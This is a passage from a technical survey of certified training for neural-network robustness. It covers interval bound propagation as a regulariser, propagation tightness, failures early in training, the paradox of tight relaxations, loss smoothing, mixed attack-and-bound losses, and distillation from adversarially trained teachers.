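where D is the total width of the gradient intervals and α sets its weight. In the example the widths are 1 and 3, so D = 4. If D were zero, the gradient would be constant and the network would be linear throughout the perturbation set. For a fixed set of weights, the width comes from unstable ReLUs, so the penalty discourages them, much as the one designed by Xiao and colleagues for exact verifiers did. It also helped with ordinary certificates. On MNIST, interval bounds certified a considerable share of the class predictions of networks trained this way, although the penalty makes no direct reference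 to margins.

Training aimed at predictions also narrowed the gradient intervals. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays, their average width was 10.2 after ordinary training and 0.026 after the prediction-based training of Gowal and colleagues. Wicker and colleagues report that their own training reduced the width by about two more orders of magnitude.

### Accuracy costs and the general claim

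In the main experiments, only training with this penalty gave non-trivial certificates for explanations. However, the appendix shows that at smaller radii on MNIST and PneumoniaMNIST, a simpler penalty on gradient size, which involves no bounds, also gave some certificates, though considerably fewer.

The costs in accuracy varied widely:

| Data | Loss of accuracy with the gradient penalty |
|---|---|
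| Adult and German Credit (financial records) | None seen |
| MNIST | About 2 points for each 0.01 added to the training radius |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 3% |
| DermaMNIST (colour images of skin conditions) | 5% |
| BloodMNIST (colour images of blood cells) | 20% |

On the financial records, an attack counted as successful if it moved gender into the five most influential features. For the three medical datasets, the training radius was 0.01 and the test radius was 0.025. On BloodMNIST, the share of images with certified explanations rose from 0 to 73%. Accuracy fell, but Wicker and colleagues believe more tuning could reduce the loss.

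On PneumoniaMNIST, again, the ordinarily trained network's explanations withstood attack on most images, but interval bounds could not certify any of them. Wicker and colleagues did not use a tighter bound or an exact verifier, so it is unknown whether these explanations were robust.

Wicker and colleagues say that this result mirrors what is known about predictions, where only certified training yields non-vacuous robustness bounds for high-dimensional inputs. They cite Gowal and colleagues, who support the claim with experiments on particular networks, radii and time limits but do not prove that other kinds of training must fail. The claim does not cover the aircraft networks above, which have only four inputs. However, exact verifiers certified adversarially trained MNIST networks with 784 inputs, and those results are harder to reconcile with it.

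In the two Wicker studies, ordinary training gave almost no certificates on image data, while training on interval bounds gave many. These results cover only the radii they chose and interval or linear bounds. Wicker and colleagues also report that they could not extend their method to large architectures such as VGG16 because the bounds become too loose, so even certified training does not guarantee a useful bound.

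### Intervals that grow during training

Abstract Gradient Training, a later method that Wicker also worked on, extends interval bounds to the training process itself. At each step, it bounds every gradient that could result if an adversary altered a limited number of training examples. It then updates an interval for each weight, so that the final intervals contain every network that training could have reached. The method subtracts the largest possible gradient from each weight's lower limit and the smallest from its upper limit, so the intervals can never shrink. For example, a single weight w with loss w²/2 has gradient w. With a learning rate of 0.1, each real step multiplies w by 0.9, so two different starting values move closer together. Interval arithmetic treats the weight and its gradient as independent, although they are the same number, and so multiplies the interval's radius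 by 1.1. After 100 steps, the true spread is about 0.00003 times its original size, while the computed spread has grown by a factor of nearly 14,000. Training steps widen the intervals as layers do in IBP, so a long enough run can produce a valid but vacuous certificate.

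## How certified training changes the weights

IBP's bound depends on a network's weights as well as on the function they compute, so training on the bound can make images certifiable without changing any prediction. It does this by pushing the network towards weights whose effects do not cancel. This pressure can also switch off most of the network's units or stop the network from learning at all.

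### The bound as a penalty on paths

A regulariser is a term in the training loss that favours some weights over others for reasons other than how well they fit the data. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) shows that the IBP loss contains one. IBP's lower bound on a margin can be written as M − ρ, where M is the centre of the computed interval and ρ is its radius. If the lowest of these bounds is −10, the cross-entropy loss lies between 10 and 10 + ln C, which is 12.3 for ten classes. Training can therefore reduce the loss by raising M or lowering ρ. M is close to the ordinary margin, because only unstable ReLUs shift the centre and networks with certified training have few of them, so ρ acts as the regulariser.

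In a network made only of affine layers, the rule r′ = |W| r gives

ρ = ε × the sum, over all paths from a pixel to the margin, of |the product of the weights on the path|.

Every path adds to ρ, including paths that cancel each other's effect on the margin. Gradient descent on ρ moves each weight towards zero, at a rate proportional to a sum over all the paths through that weight, where each path contributes the product of the absolute values of its other weights.

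Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, adds the sum of squared weights to the loss. Two small networks show the difference. Network A computes ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) and network B computes 0.25 × ReLU(4x). Both output x whenever x is positive. At x = 1 with ε = 0.1:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| True output radius | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| IBP radius | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Sum of squared weights | 7 | 16.06 |

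Network A has the lower weight decay penalty, and B has the smaller IBP radius. The gradients of the two penalties also differ. In network A, the two first-layer weights are u₁ = 2 and u₂ = 1, and the IBP radius is 0.1 × (u₁ + u₂). Minimising the radius reduces both weights by equal amounts, so their difference stays at 1 and the output does not change. The radius falls until u₂ reaches 0, which removes the second path. Weight decay shrinks u₁ twice as fast as u₂, which changes the output.

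An attack-based loss depends on the true radius, 0.1 × (u₁ − u₂). Gradient descent on this loss lowers u₁ and raises u₂, which makes the network less sensitive by strengthening the cancellation. If u₁ falls by as much as u₂ rises, the IBP radius does not change.

Weight decay discourages cancellation indirectly. The smallest sum of squared weights that produces this function is 2, and no weights that reach this minimum have cancelling paths. But weight decay doesn't depend on ε or on whether an image is already certified. With two classes, the slope of the IBP loss with respect to ρ is 0.993 when the lower bound on the margin is −5 and 0.007 when it is +5, so the penalty almost disappears for images whose lower bound is well above zero.

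Networks trained with the IBP penalty still need ordinary regularisation. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained the main certified methods under common conditions for their benchmark, *CTBENCH*, and found that networks trained with published settings often overfitted strongly. They added a penalty on the absolute size of the weights and increased it until training and validation performance roughly matched.

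### Propagation tightness and the sign condition

Mao and colleagues, in their study of IBP training, measure how much cancellation the bound misses. Their propagation tightness τ is the radius of the smallest box around the true outputs divided by the radius that IBP computes. For two affine layers and an input radius of ε in every coordinate, this is

τ = |W₂W₁| ε / (|W₂| |W₁| ε),

with one value for each output. A value of 1 means that IBP is exact, and a value near 0 means that the bound is almost all slack. Network A above has a tightness of 1/3 and network B has a tightness of 1. Multiplying a layer's weights by a constant scales both radii equally and leaves τ unchanged.

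IBP is exact for every input box if and only if, for each input and each output, no two paths between them have weights of opposite sign. Networks with some negative weights can also meet this condition. Take two hidden units

h₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ + 2x₂,

each with radius 3ε, and two outputs

z₁ = h₁ + h₂ = 3x₁ + 3x₂,

z₂ = −h₁ − 2h₂ = −4x₁ − 5x₂.

All paths to z₁ are positive and all paths to z₂ are negative. IBP gives the true radii, 6ε and 9ε.

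If the second output is instead z₂ = h₁ − h₂ = x₁ − x₂, the input x₁ reaches it by one path of weight 2 and another of weight −1. IBP still adds the radii of h₁ and h₂ and gets 6ε, but the true radius is 2ε, so the tightness of this output falls to 1/3.

No other choice of nonzero weights would make IBP exact for a network of this kind that computes 3x₁ + 3x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Suppose a hidden unit has incoming weights p and q from the two inputs and outgoing weights r and s to the two outputs. Its four paths have weights rp, rq, sp and sq. Their product is (pqrs)², which is positive, so an even number of them are negative. If IBP is exact, each path has the same sign as the total effect of its input on its output, so an even number of the total effects must also be negative. But 3x₁ + 3x₂ and x₁ − x₂ have exactly one negative coefficient between them. The same argument applies to any network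 of this kind in which one output responds to the sum of two inputs and another responds to their difference.

Setting some weights to zero can avoid this restriction. If h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, the network can compute both outputs with exact bounds, but it needs a separate hidden unit for each input. Mao and colleagues show that, without zeros, the signs in one row and one column of a matrix of effects from d inputs to d outputs determine all the others. With ten inputs and ten outputs, only 19 of the 100 signs can be chosen freely. The conditions are even stricter for deeper networks.

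### Linear networks before and after training

For a two-layer linear network with random normal weights, Mao and colleagues derive an exact formula for τ, using the ratio of the average radii. For a hidden layer of n units it is close to

τ ≈ √(π / 2n).

This gives a tightness of 0.056 for 500 units and 0.028 for 2,000. Tightness falls at least exponentially with depth. For six layers with at least 500 units each, it is at most 0.056³, or about 0.0002. In a wide two-layer ReLU network, tightness is about 1.4 times its value in a linear network, because only about half the units are active and fewer terms can cancel.

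They also prove, under strong assumptions, that a small gradient step on the part of the loss that IBP adds to the ordinary loss cannot reduce tightness in linear networks. The first assumption is that every entry of the true matrix |W₂W₁| is the same fraction τ, the tightness, of the corresponding entry of the IBP matrix |W₂| |W₁|. The second is that changing the weights alters the true matrix proportionally much less than it alters the IBP matrix. This second assumption partly builds in the conclusion, because it makes the bound easier to change than the function. The theorem also leaves out the ordinary loss, which may raise or lower τ. The evidence that training tightens the bounds in practice therefore comes mostly from experiments.

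Another of their results concerns narrow layers. Suppose the data lie in a randomly oriented k-dimensional subspace of a much larger input space, and a linear network compresses them to k hidden units and then reconstructs them. The network reproduces each data point exactly but enlarges a box around it. For k = 100, the smallest box containing the true outputs has about 8 times the input radius on average, and the box IBP computes has about 64 times. If the hidden layer is as wide as the input, the network can copy each coordinate, and both boxes keep the input radius. Networks trained with IBP should therefore benefit from width even when the data are low-dimensional.

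### Measurements on ReLU networks

The smallest output box of a ReLU network is too hard to compute in general, so Mao and colleagues compare how fast the smallest box and the IBP box start to grow as the input box expands from a single image. This requires only the weights of the units that are active at that image. When they checked this on a small MNIST network against exact values from mixed integer programming, the error was at most 0.5% up to the training radius of 0.05 and 2.2% at 0.1.

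They then trained the same four-layer convolutional design on CIFAR-10 with PGD, IBP and three other methods. COLT combines adversarial training with a relaxation tighter than intervals. IBP-R adds a weak IBP penalty to adversarial training. SABR, the method of Müller and colleagues, applies IBP to a small box around an adversarial example. Certified accuracies come from a branch-and-bound verifier, and those for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications.

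| Training | Tightness at 2/255 | Certified at 2/255 | Tightness at 8/255 | Certified at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | – | 0.007 | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 60.7% | 0.057 | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 62.0% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 57.7% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 51.3% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

IBP's box grows hundreds or thousands of times too fast after PGD training, but is almost exact after IBP training at 8/255. Mao and colleagues conclude that methods without IBP do not increase tightness. This is slightly too strong, since COLT uses no interval bounds and still reached about eight times the tightness of PGD, though far less than IBP.

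A network can have high certified accuracy without tight bounds. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, IBP had by far the tightest bounds but the lowest certified accuracy of the four methods with a reported figure. A branch-and-bound verifier can certify networks with very loose interval bounds, and at this radius, weights that make interval bounds exact reduce robust accuracy more than they help verification. At 8/255, however, the two methods with the tightest bounds also had the highest certified accuracies.

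In a separate experiment with a three-layer convolutional network, Mao and colleagues varied the training radius from 0.00001 to 0.05. Tightness rose with the radius under IBP and SABR, reaching as high as 0.98, but hardly changed under PGD.

SABR can train a network to be robust at radius ε while propagating a smaller box of radius λε. Mao and colleagues trained networks with several combinations of λ and ε and found that tightness depended mainly on the product λε. For a seven-layer network at ε = 2/255, reducing λ from 1 improved both clean and certified accuracy until λ reached 0.4, where tightness fell below 0.5.

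The experiments on network shape agree with the linear theory. Mao and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP at 2/255. To test how well each network could fit the data, they measured the share of training images that interval bounds could certify. The share peaked at seven layers. Tightness fell quickly up to that depth and then rose again, a sign that the penalty restricted the deeper networks more. Widening the seven-layer network from half to 16 times its standard width kept raising the share, though by less each time, while tightness fell gradually.

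Wider networks usually had higher certified accuracy on test images, but the size of the gain varied. For a fully connected MNIST network with six hidden layers, trained with IBP at ε = 0.1, going from 100 to 400 units per layer raised certified accuracy from 67.71% to 79.89% and lowered tightness from 0.871 to 0.803. For the seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, doubling the width raised certified accuracy from 55.85% to 56.18% with IBP and from 62.84% to 63.28% with SABR. With IBP at 8/255, however, Mao and colleagues' results show certified accuracy falling from 34.17% to 33.98%, although they write that width helped in every setting.

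### Units that switch off

Cancelling paths are only one source of width. Training can also lower ρ by switching a unit off, which removes every path through it.

A unit with the input interval [−0.2, 0.6] has an output interval of width 0.6. Lowering its bias by 0.6 shifts the input interval to [−0.8, 0] and reduces the output width to 0. Raising the bias by 0.2 instead shifts the input interval to [0, 0.8] and increases the output width to 0.8. The radius term therefore pushes the bias of every unstable unit down. It has no effect on the bias of a unit that is always on, because shifting that unit's interval does not change its width. Once a unit is off throughout an image's box, no gradient from that image passes through it, and a unit that is off for every image stops learning.

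Shi and colleagues found that in a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network without batch normalisation, at ε = 8/255, 90.57% of the units were off throughout the box, 7.37% were on throughout, and about 2% were unstable. They consider many of the inactive units essentially dead, which reduces the network's capacity. Mao, Balauca and Vechev also report that networks with certified training have sparser activations.

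Inactive units help explain why the size of the propagated box matters so much. Müller and colleagues show that for a very small box, the average output width of a ReLU layer is proportional to the share of active units, but for a very large box it is half the incoming width, whatever the share. In a layer where most units are inactive, a larger box therefore produces nonzero output width at units that would have output only zero for a smaller box. If the interval centres follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5, doubling the radius from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the average output radius by 4.8.

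The affine layers still widen the intervals after training. Müller and colleagues found that most of the layers they measured multiplied the radius by 10 to 100. High tightness means only that the true output range grows at nearly the same rate as the bound.

### Failures at the start of training

Standard random weights make the intervals so wide at the start of training that a network can collapse into a constant classifier. This probably happened to Gowal and colleagues' networks when they trained without a schedule for ε. If the lowest IBP margin for an image is −1,000, the loss is about 1,000, and almost all of it comes from ρ. Giving all ten classes the same score reduces the loss to ln 10, or about 2.3, at any ε.

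Raising ε slowly avoids this, but it takes a long time. Gowal and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 3,200 epochs, and a later method used 900 of its 2,000 epochs for warm-up. Shi and colleagues tried to remove the need for such schedules with three changes.

Certified training can start from smaller weights, drawn for a layer with n inputs from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n. This keeps the average interval width constant from layer to layer. For n = 512 the standard deviation is 0.0049, about 13 times smaller than with Kaiming initialisation. The smaller weights also shrink the ordinary activations, so the network's outputs barely vary between images at first. Tightness does not improve, because rescaling the weights cannot change it.

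Adding batch normalisation after every layer, using the mean and standard deviation from unperturbed images, restores the size of the signals and moves the intervals back towards zero, so fewer units are permanently off. In the CIFAR-10 network above, the share of units that were always on rose from 7.37% to 21.30%, and the verified error fell from 69.91% to 65.58%. Normalisation also undoes some of the benefit of the smaller weights, because dividing by a small standard deviation widens the intervals again. In the first epoch, the new initialisation still made the last layer's intervals about 100 times narrower relative to the input, if the published logarithms are natural. Within a few epochs, this advantage fell to a factor of about two.

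Two extra penalties apply during warm-up. One applies to any layer whose average interval is more than twice as wide as the input's. The other applies when the units that are always on contribute more than twice as much to a layer's mean or variance as those that are always off, or vice versa. Both penalties fade to zero as ε reaches its final value. Shi and colleagues warn that without batch normalisation, a network can satisfy the width penalty trivially by making all its outputs small.

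They tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with 160 epochs, averaging five runs of each:

| Changes to IBP training | Verified error |
|---|---|
| None | 69.43% |
| Batch normalisation in the convolutional layers only | 69.21% |
| Batch normalisation in every layer | 67.01% |
| The same, with new initial weights | 67.63% |
| The same, with new initial weights and the width penalty | 66.74% |
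| The same, with new initial weights and the balance penalty | 66.46% |
| The same, with both penalties but standard initial weights | 66.34% |
| All changes | 65.58% |

Batch normalisation accounts for more than half of the improvement. The new initial weights did not help on their own and seem to help only when the penalties keep the intervals narrow afterwards. The full method beat the 66.62% that the 2,000-epoch method reached, with about a twentieth of the computation.

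Mao, Balauca and Vechev report that later IBP-based methods adopted these changes and that several implementations handled batch normalisation incorrectly. Some recomputed the mean and standard deviation between the ordinary loss and the robust loss, so the two losses in a single training step came from slightly different networks. Correcting this and tuning the other settings raised IBP's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from Shi and colleagues' 52.85% to 55.99%, though part of the gain may come from a stronger verifier.

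### When IBP training provably succeeds

Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, IBP training eventually produces a network whose interval bounds certify every training image. The bounds then give the exact robust accuracy on those images, which is 100%.

The theorem's conditions are far from practice. The network has two classes, one hidden layer and random starting weights, and only the first layer learns. Training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps, and ε stays fixed. No permitted version of one training image may be a multiple of a permitted version of another. The hidden layer must be very wide, and ε must be below a limit proportional to 1/(d^2.5 n³) for n training images with d pixels. With 784 pixels and 1,000 images, the denominator is about 1.7 × 10^16, so the theorem covers only radii far smaller than any in use.

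If ε is above the limit, the proof fails however wide the network is. Similar proofs for ordinary training always work for a wide enough network, because the weights' combined change can grow with the square root of the width while each weight stays close to its starting value. Under IBP, wider layers have looser bounds, so the part of the starting loss that comes from ε can grow at the same rate, and extra width then doesn't help unless ε is small.

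Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained two-layer networks to tell twos from fives in MNIST, keeping ε fixed throughout each run. At ε = 0.04, the training error stayed far from zero even with 80,000 hidden units, and at larger radii the networks did no better than guessing. Gowal and colleagues were able to train deeper networks on all ten digits at ε = 0.4 by raising ε gradually. No convergence theorem yet explains why this works.

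## Which bound to train on

IBP's bounds are looser than those of any other method described so far, so one would expect training on a tighter bound to yield better certificates. It has often yielded worse ones. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, compared five bounding methods, first as verifiers and then as training losses. To score tightness, they took one ordinarily trained MNIST network, plotted the share of test images that each method could certify at radii from 0 to 0.07, and measured the area under the curve. They then trained the same convolutional design on each bound and certified the result with the bound they had trained it on, at ε = 0.3:

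| Bound | Tightness score | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The four tighter methods all track linear relations between units, but they treat unstable ReLUs differently. hBox lets the output be anything from 0 to u, as IBP does. DeepZ encloses the ReLU between the top of the triangle and a parallel line through the origin. CROWN uses the same upper line, with a lower line whose slope is 0 if more of the input interval lies below zero and 1 if more lies above. CROWN-IBP uses IBP to bound all hidden units and runs CROWN's backward calculation only once, for the margins, so its computation grows in proportion to the network's depth, while CROWN's grows with the square of the depth.

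Zhang and colleagues, who proposed CROWN-IBP in 2019, did not rely on that bound alone. Their loss uses the margin bound

β · (CROWN-IBP bound) + (1 − β) · (IBP bound),

and β can fall from 1 to 0 while ε rises. A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so this loss is as sound as IBP's. The tighter bound guides training early on, when IBP's intervals are widest, and IBP takes over later. Jovanović and colleagues report that this mixture can often outperform IBP. The 75.4% in the table comes from keeping β at 1 throughout, so the paradox concerns training on a single tight bound.

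On any network, hBox certifies every image that IBP certifies, so the best weights for IBP would score at least as well under hBox. Good weights for hBox therefore exist, and its worse results suggest that gradient descent did not find them. The argument has a small gap, because training minimises a loss on the training images rather than the certified error on the test images.

### Jumps and sensitivity

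Jovanović and colleagues attribute the difficulty to two properties of the loss, discontinuity and sensitivity. A loss is discontinuous if a tiny change in the weights can make it jump. The earlier toy margin shows this for hBox if we add a trainable bias w to both units:

M(x) = 0.4 + ReLU(x + w) − ReLU(x + w), with x between −1 and 1.

The true margin is 0.4 for every w. When w is between −1 and 1, both units are unstable and hBox gives the bound 0.4 − (1 + w). At w = 1 both units become stable, hBox replaces each output with x + w, the two cancel, and the bound jumps from −1.6 to 0.4. At w = 0.9, a small increase would reach the jump, but the slope of the bound there is −1, so gradient ascent lowers w until both units switch off at w = −1. IBP's bound stays at −1.6 for every w above 1, so it has no jump.

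CROWN's bounds jump for another reason. When a unit's interval goes from mostly negative to mostly positive, the slope of the lower line switches from 0 to 1. For ReLU(x + w), the lower bound therefore drops from 0 to −1 as w rises past 0.

Sensitivity describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. The slope of the triangle's top is u/(u − l), where both u and l depend on the weights, and each further layer combines many such ratios. Jovanović and colleagues move the first-layer weights along a line and work out the highest degree of the polynomials that can appear in the bound. For IBP and hBox the degree is 1, so the bound is made of straight pieces. With three layers of weights and 100 units per layer, the degree can reach 20,100 for CROWN-IBP and 60,000 for DeepZ and CROWN, according to their formulas. Functions of such high degree can have many local optima where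 gradient descent gets stuck.

Those degrees are upper limits, so they don't show how irregular the loss is in practice. When plotted along such a line, the bounds of a trained MNIST network had jumps for hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP but not for IBP or DeepZ. DeepZ, though continuous, became highly sensitive very early in certified training.

They repeated the training comparison on six combinations of dataset and network. IBP came first in five, and in the sixth CROWN-IBP beat it by 41.1% to 40.4%. All six used large radii, 0.3 or 8/255. IBP is the only one of the five bounds that is both continuous and insensitive. The ranking therefore fits the explanation, but it would fit any other advantage unique to IBP equally well.

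To isolate the effect of jumps, Jovanović and colleagues also loosened IBP by widening every interval before each ReLU. One version always added the same amount, ω, at both ends. The others added an amount between 0 and ω that jumped as the weights changed, which gives tighter but discontinuous bounds. With ω = 2 on MNIST, the continuous version reached an average certified accuracy of 73.4% over four runs, and the version with the fewest jumps reached 78.3%. Accuracy fell to 68.0% with a hundred times as many jumps, and to 11.3%, which is vacuous, with a thousand times as many. Jumps alone can evidently ruin training, though a few are worth accepting for tighter bounds.

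None of the modified versions of the tight relaxations beat IBP. For instance, always giving CROWN's lower line a slope of 1 for unstable units removes the switch in slope, but it creates a new jump where a unit turns off. Using the same line for units that are off removes that jump too, but makes the bounds much looser. Training with either version gave worse results than training with CROWN.

### Training on a smoothed loss

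Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested the explanation by smoothing the loss instead of changing the relaxation. They replaced the loss at the current weights with its average over nearby weights, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They proved that if the original loss does not grow too quickly, this average is continuous and differentiable even when the original loss is discontinuous. They also proved that the average has less sharp local optima.

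In the hBox example at w = 0.9, averaging with σ = 0.1 changes the slope from −1 to about +4 because some sampled values lie beyond the jump. Gradient ascent then raises w. With σ = 0.02, hardly any samples reach the jump, and the slope stays near −1. With σ = 2, the slope is only about 0.05 because averaging over such a wide range makes the function almost flat. Balauca and colleagues saw the same pattern on a real network. A σ of 0.000001 left a bad local minimum in place, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 flattened the loss almost completely.

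Computing the average exactly is infeasible, so they estimate its slope. Their first method, PGPE, uses no gradients. It draws 128 random changes to the weights, evaluates the loss after adding and after subtracting each one, and moves the weights along each change in proportion to the difference. These are the certified accuracies for a small convolutional network, all from the same exact verifier:

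| Data and ε | IBP, ordinary gradients | CROWN, ordinary gradients | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

IBP gives the best result in every row with ordinary gradients, and CROWN does with PGPE. This supports the claim that optimisation was the obstacle. At the two larger radii, however, IBP with ordinary gradients gives the best of the four results. Balauca and colleagues think this is because large radii need stronger regularisation.

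PGPE also differs from ordinary training in using crude slope estimates and in starting from adversarially trained networks. IBP's loss was already continuous, so its drop of three to four points under PGPE shows how much the crude estimates can hurt results. IBP's bounds are extremely loose on adversarially trained networks, so starting from them may have favoured CROWN in the comparison.

The second method, RGS, averages the gradients at two randomly shifted sets of weights. It only doubles the computation needed for training and runs up to 40 times faster than PGPE. But when the loss has jumps, averaging its gradients does not give the gradient of the averaged loss. In the hBox example with σ = 0.1, the average gradient is −0.84, so gradient ascent still moves away from the jump. Any benefit from RGS must therefore come at least partly from something other than removing jumps, such as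 escaping poor local optima.

On a five-layer CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, RGS raised certified accuracy after CROWN training from 53.16% to 54.91%. IBP reached only 45.36% on the same network, so CROWN was already far ahead without smoothing. The paradox therefore does not always hold. Tight bounds appear to matter more at small radii and in deeper networks, where IBP's errors compound. Balauca and colleagues did not have enough computing power to train the field's standard seven-layer network with CROWN, and on that network, methods using IBP still reach higher certified accuracy than the team's best result.

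### Between an attack and a full bound

Adversarial training can underestimate the worst-case loss and IBP training can overestimate it, so most recent methods use a loss somewhere between the two. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) calls a family of such losses expressive if increasing a single parameter, α, from 0 to 1 raises the loss continuously from the attack-based value to the IBP value.

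SABR, the method of Müller and colleagues, does this by shrinking the input box:

1. Attack the image to find an adversarial example within ε.
2. Move each pixel of that example, if necessary, until it is within (1 − λ)ε of its original value. This point is the centre of the new box.
3. Run IBP on the box of radius λε around the centre, and compute the loss from the resulting margins.

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, ε is 0.1 and λ is 0.1. If the attack raises the pixel to 0.6, step 2 moves it back to 0.59, and IBP receives the interval from 0.58 to 0.60 instead of 0.4 to 0.6. The small box always contains the adversarial example and stays within the permitted set. Setting λ = 0 gives adversarial training, and λ = 1 gives IBP.

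TAPS splits the network instead. IBP bounds the first part, which gives a box of possible values for the units at the split, and PGD then searches that box for the values that produce the worst output from the second part. The box is too large, but PGD may miss its worst point, so the two errors partly offset each other. To train both parts together, *TAPS* (2023), by Mao, Müller and colleagues, introduces a "gradient connector" that passes gradients from the points PGD finds back to the limits of the box. A variant, STAPS, starts from SABR's small box.

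TAPS runs a separate attack for each class, which makes it slow. With ten classes, eight attack steps and a split that divides the computation equally, TAPS takes 46 times as much computation as ordinary training and SABR takes 10 times as much, according to the published formulas.

De Palma and colleagues show that much simpler mixtures are also expressive. Let M_adv be the margin at the attacked image, M_IBP the lower bound from IBP and α the weight on IBP. With two classes, the loss for a margin M is ℓ(M) = ln(1 + e^(−M)), and their two main methods are

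CC-IBP: ℓ((1 − α) · M_adv + α · M_IBP)

MTL-IBP: (1 − α) · ℓ(M_adv) + α · ℓ(M_IBP)

CC-IBP resembles the CROWN-IBP mixture, with an attacked margin in place of the tighter bound and a weight that stays constant throughout training.

Suppose an image has an attacked margin of +2 and an IBP margin of −20, and α = 0.1. CC-IBP mixes the margins first, which gives 1.8 − 2 = −0.2 and a loss of about 0.80. MTL-IBP first computes the two losses, 0.127 and 20, and then takes their weighted average, which is about 2.11. Because the cross-entropy is convex, CC-IBP's loss is never larger than MTL-IBP's.

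The slopes show what each loss rewards:

| | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.80 | 2.11 |
| Rate of fall as the attacked margin rises | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Rate of fall as the IBP margin rises | 0.055 | 0.10 |

A small increase in the attacked margin lowers CC-IBP's loss nine times as much as an equal increase in the IBP margin, whatever the two margins are. With MTL-IBP, the two increases lower the loss almost equally here, because the image already withstands the attack but its bound is still very poor. If the attacked margin rose to 8 and the IBP margin stayed at −20, CC-IBP's loss would fall to about 0.006, and the image would have almost no effect on training. MTL-IBP's loss would still be 2.00, nearly all of it from the bound.

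De Palma and colleagues found that the choice of formula mattered less than tuning α well. A third version, Exp-IBP, mixes the logarithms of the losses. It gives only 0.21 in this example, and it also matched the best methods of the time. They also found that approximating the worst-case loss more closely did not necessarily give a better network. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by TAPS's developers that its results come from a more precise approximation.

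### Where the certificate comes from

These mixed losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss. In the example, the true worst margin could be anywhere from −20 to +2. If it is −1, the true loss is 1.31, which CC-IBP underestimates and MTL-IBP overestimates. If it is −5, the true loss is about 5.01, and both methods' losses are too low. SABR does not cover adversarial examples outside its small box, and the attack in TAPS can miss the worst point, so their losses can also be too low.

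A low training loss therefore does not prove that the network is robust on a given image, but the certificate doesn't rely on that loss. After training, a sound verifier bounds the worst-case margin over the full perturbation set, and its proof is valid regardless of how training chose the weights.

That verifier usually has to be stronger than IBP. CC-IBP's loss can be close to zero on an image whose IBP margin is still −20, which IBP cannot certify. A branch-and-bound verifier may succeed on that image, because the small IBP term in the loss has tightened the bounds and reduced instability enough to keep the number of cases manageable. According to De Palma and colleagues, the best α depends on the verifier, and less precise verifiers need a larger α. If α is too small, even an exact verifier runs out of time.

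*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez del Rincón and Sharma, June 2026) gives figures for one such method. The weight on IBP was 0.5 at the larger radii (0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10) and between 0.005 and 0.01 at the smaller ones. The verification procedure first attacks each correctly classified image. If the attack fails, it tries IBP, CROWN, α-CROWN and finally branch and bound, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, training took about 4 hours and certification about 10 hours. At 2/255, where the IBP weight was 0.01, training took about 7 hours and certification three days.

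### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Adversarially trained networks are usually more accurate than certified ones. Two methods from 2026 try to transfer some of that accuracy through knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. In both methods, the teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the student, and its weights stay fixed.

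*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) presents CC-Dist, which distils a teacher's features, meaning the values that enter the last layer, into a student. The target is the teacher's features on the unaltered image. For each feature, CC-Dist mixes the student's value on the attacked image separately with IBP's lower and upper limits, using the same α as in CC-IBP. It then penalises the larger of the two squared distances between the mixed limits and the target. For example, if the student's value on the attacked image is 1.0, IBP's limits are 0 and 6, and α is 0.1, the mixed limits are 0.9 and 1.5. With a target of 1.0, the penalty is 0.5² = 0.25. Training adds these penalties to the CC-IBP loss.

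Over six runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, distillation raised average clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by about a point, but the change in certified accuracy was well within the variation between runs. Adding similar penalties to SABR and MTL-IBP also helped at 2/255 but gave no clear gain at 8/255.

The student's certified robustness does not come from the teacher. On the first 500 test images at 2/255, De Palma could certify 1.2% for the teacher and 64.4% for the student. The weight on the distillation penalty also has to be moderate. As the weight increased at this radius, clean accuracy and resistance to attacks improved steadily, while certified accuracy rose and then fell. Certified accuracy peaked at a lower value with only IBP and CROWN as verifiers than with branch and bound.

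The method of Melis and colleagues, AD-CERT, distils class probabilities and keeps the teacher out of the bounds altogether. Its loss is

(1 − α) · KL(teacher on the unaltered image, student on the attacked image) + α · (IBP loss),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. This is MTL-IBP with the teacher's probabilities in place of the true label in the attack term.

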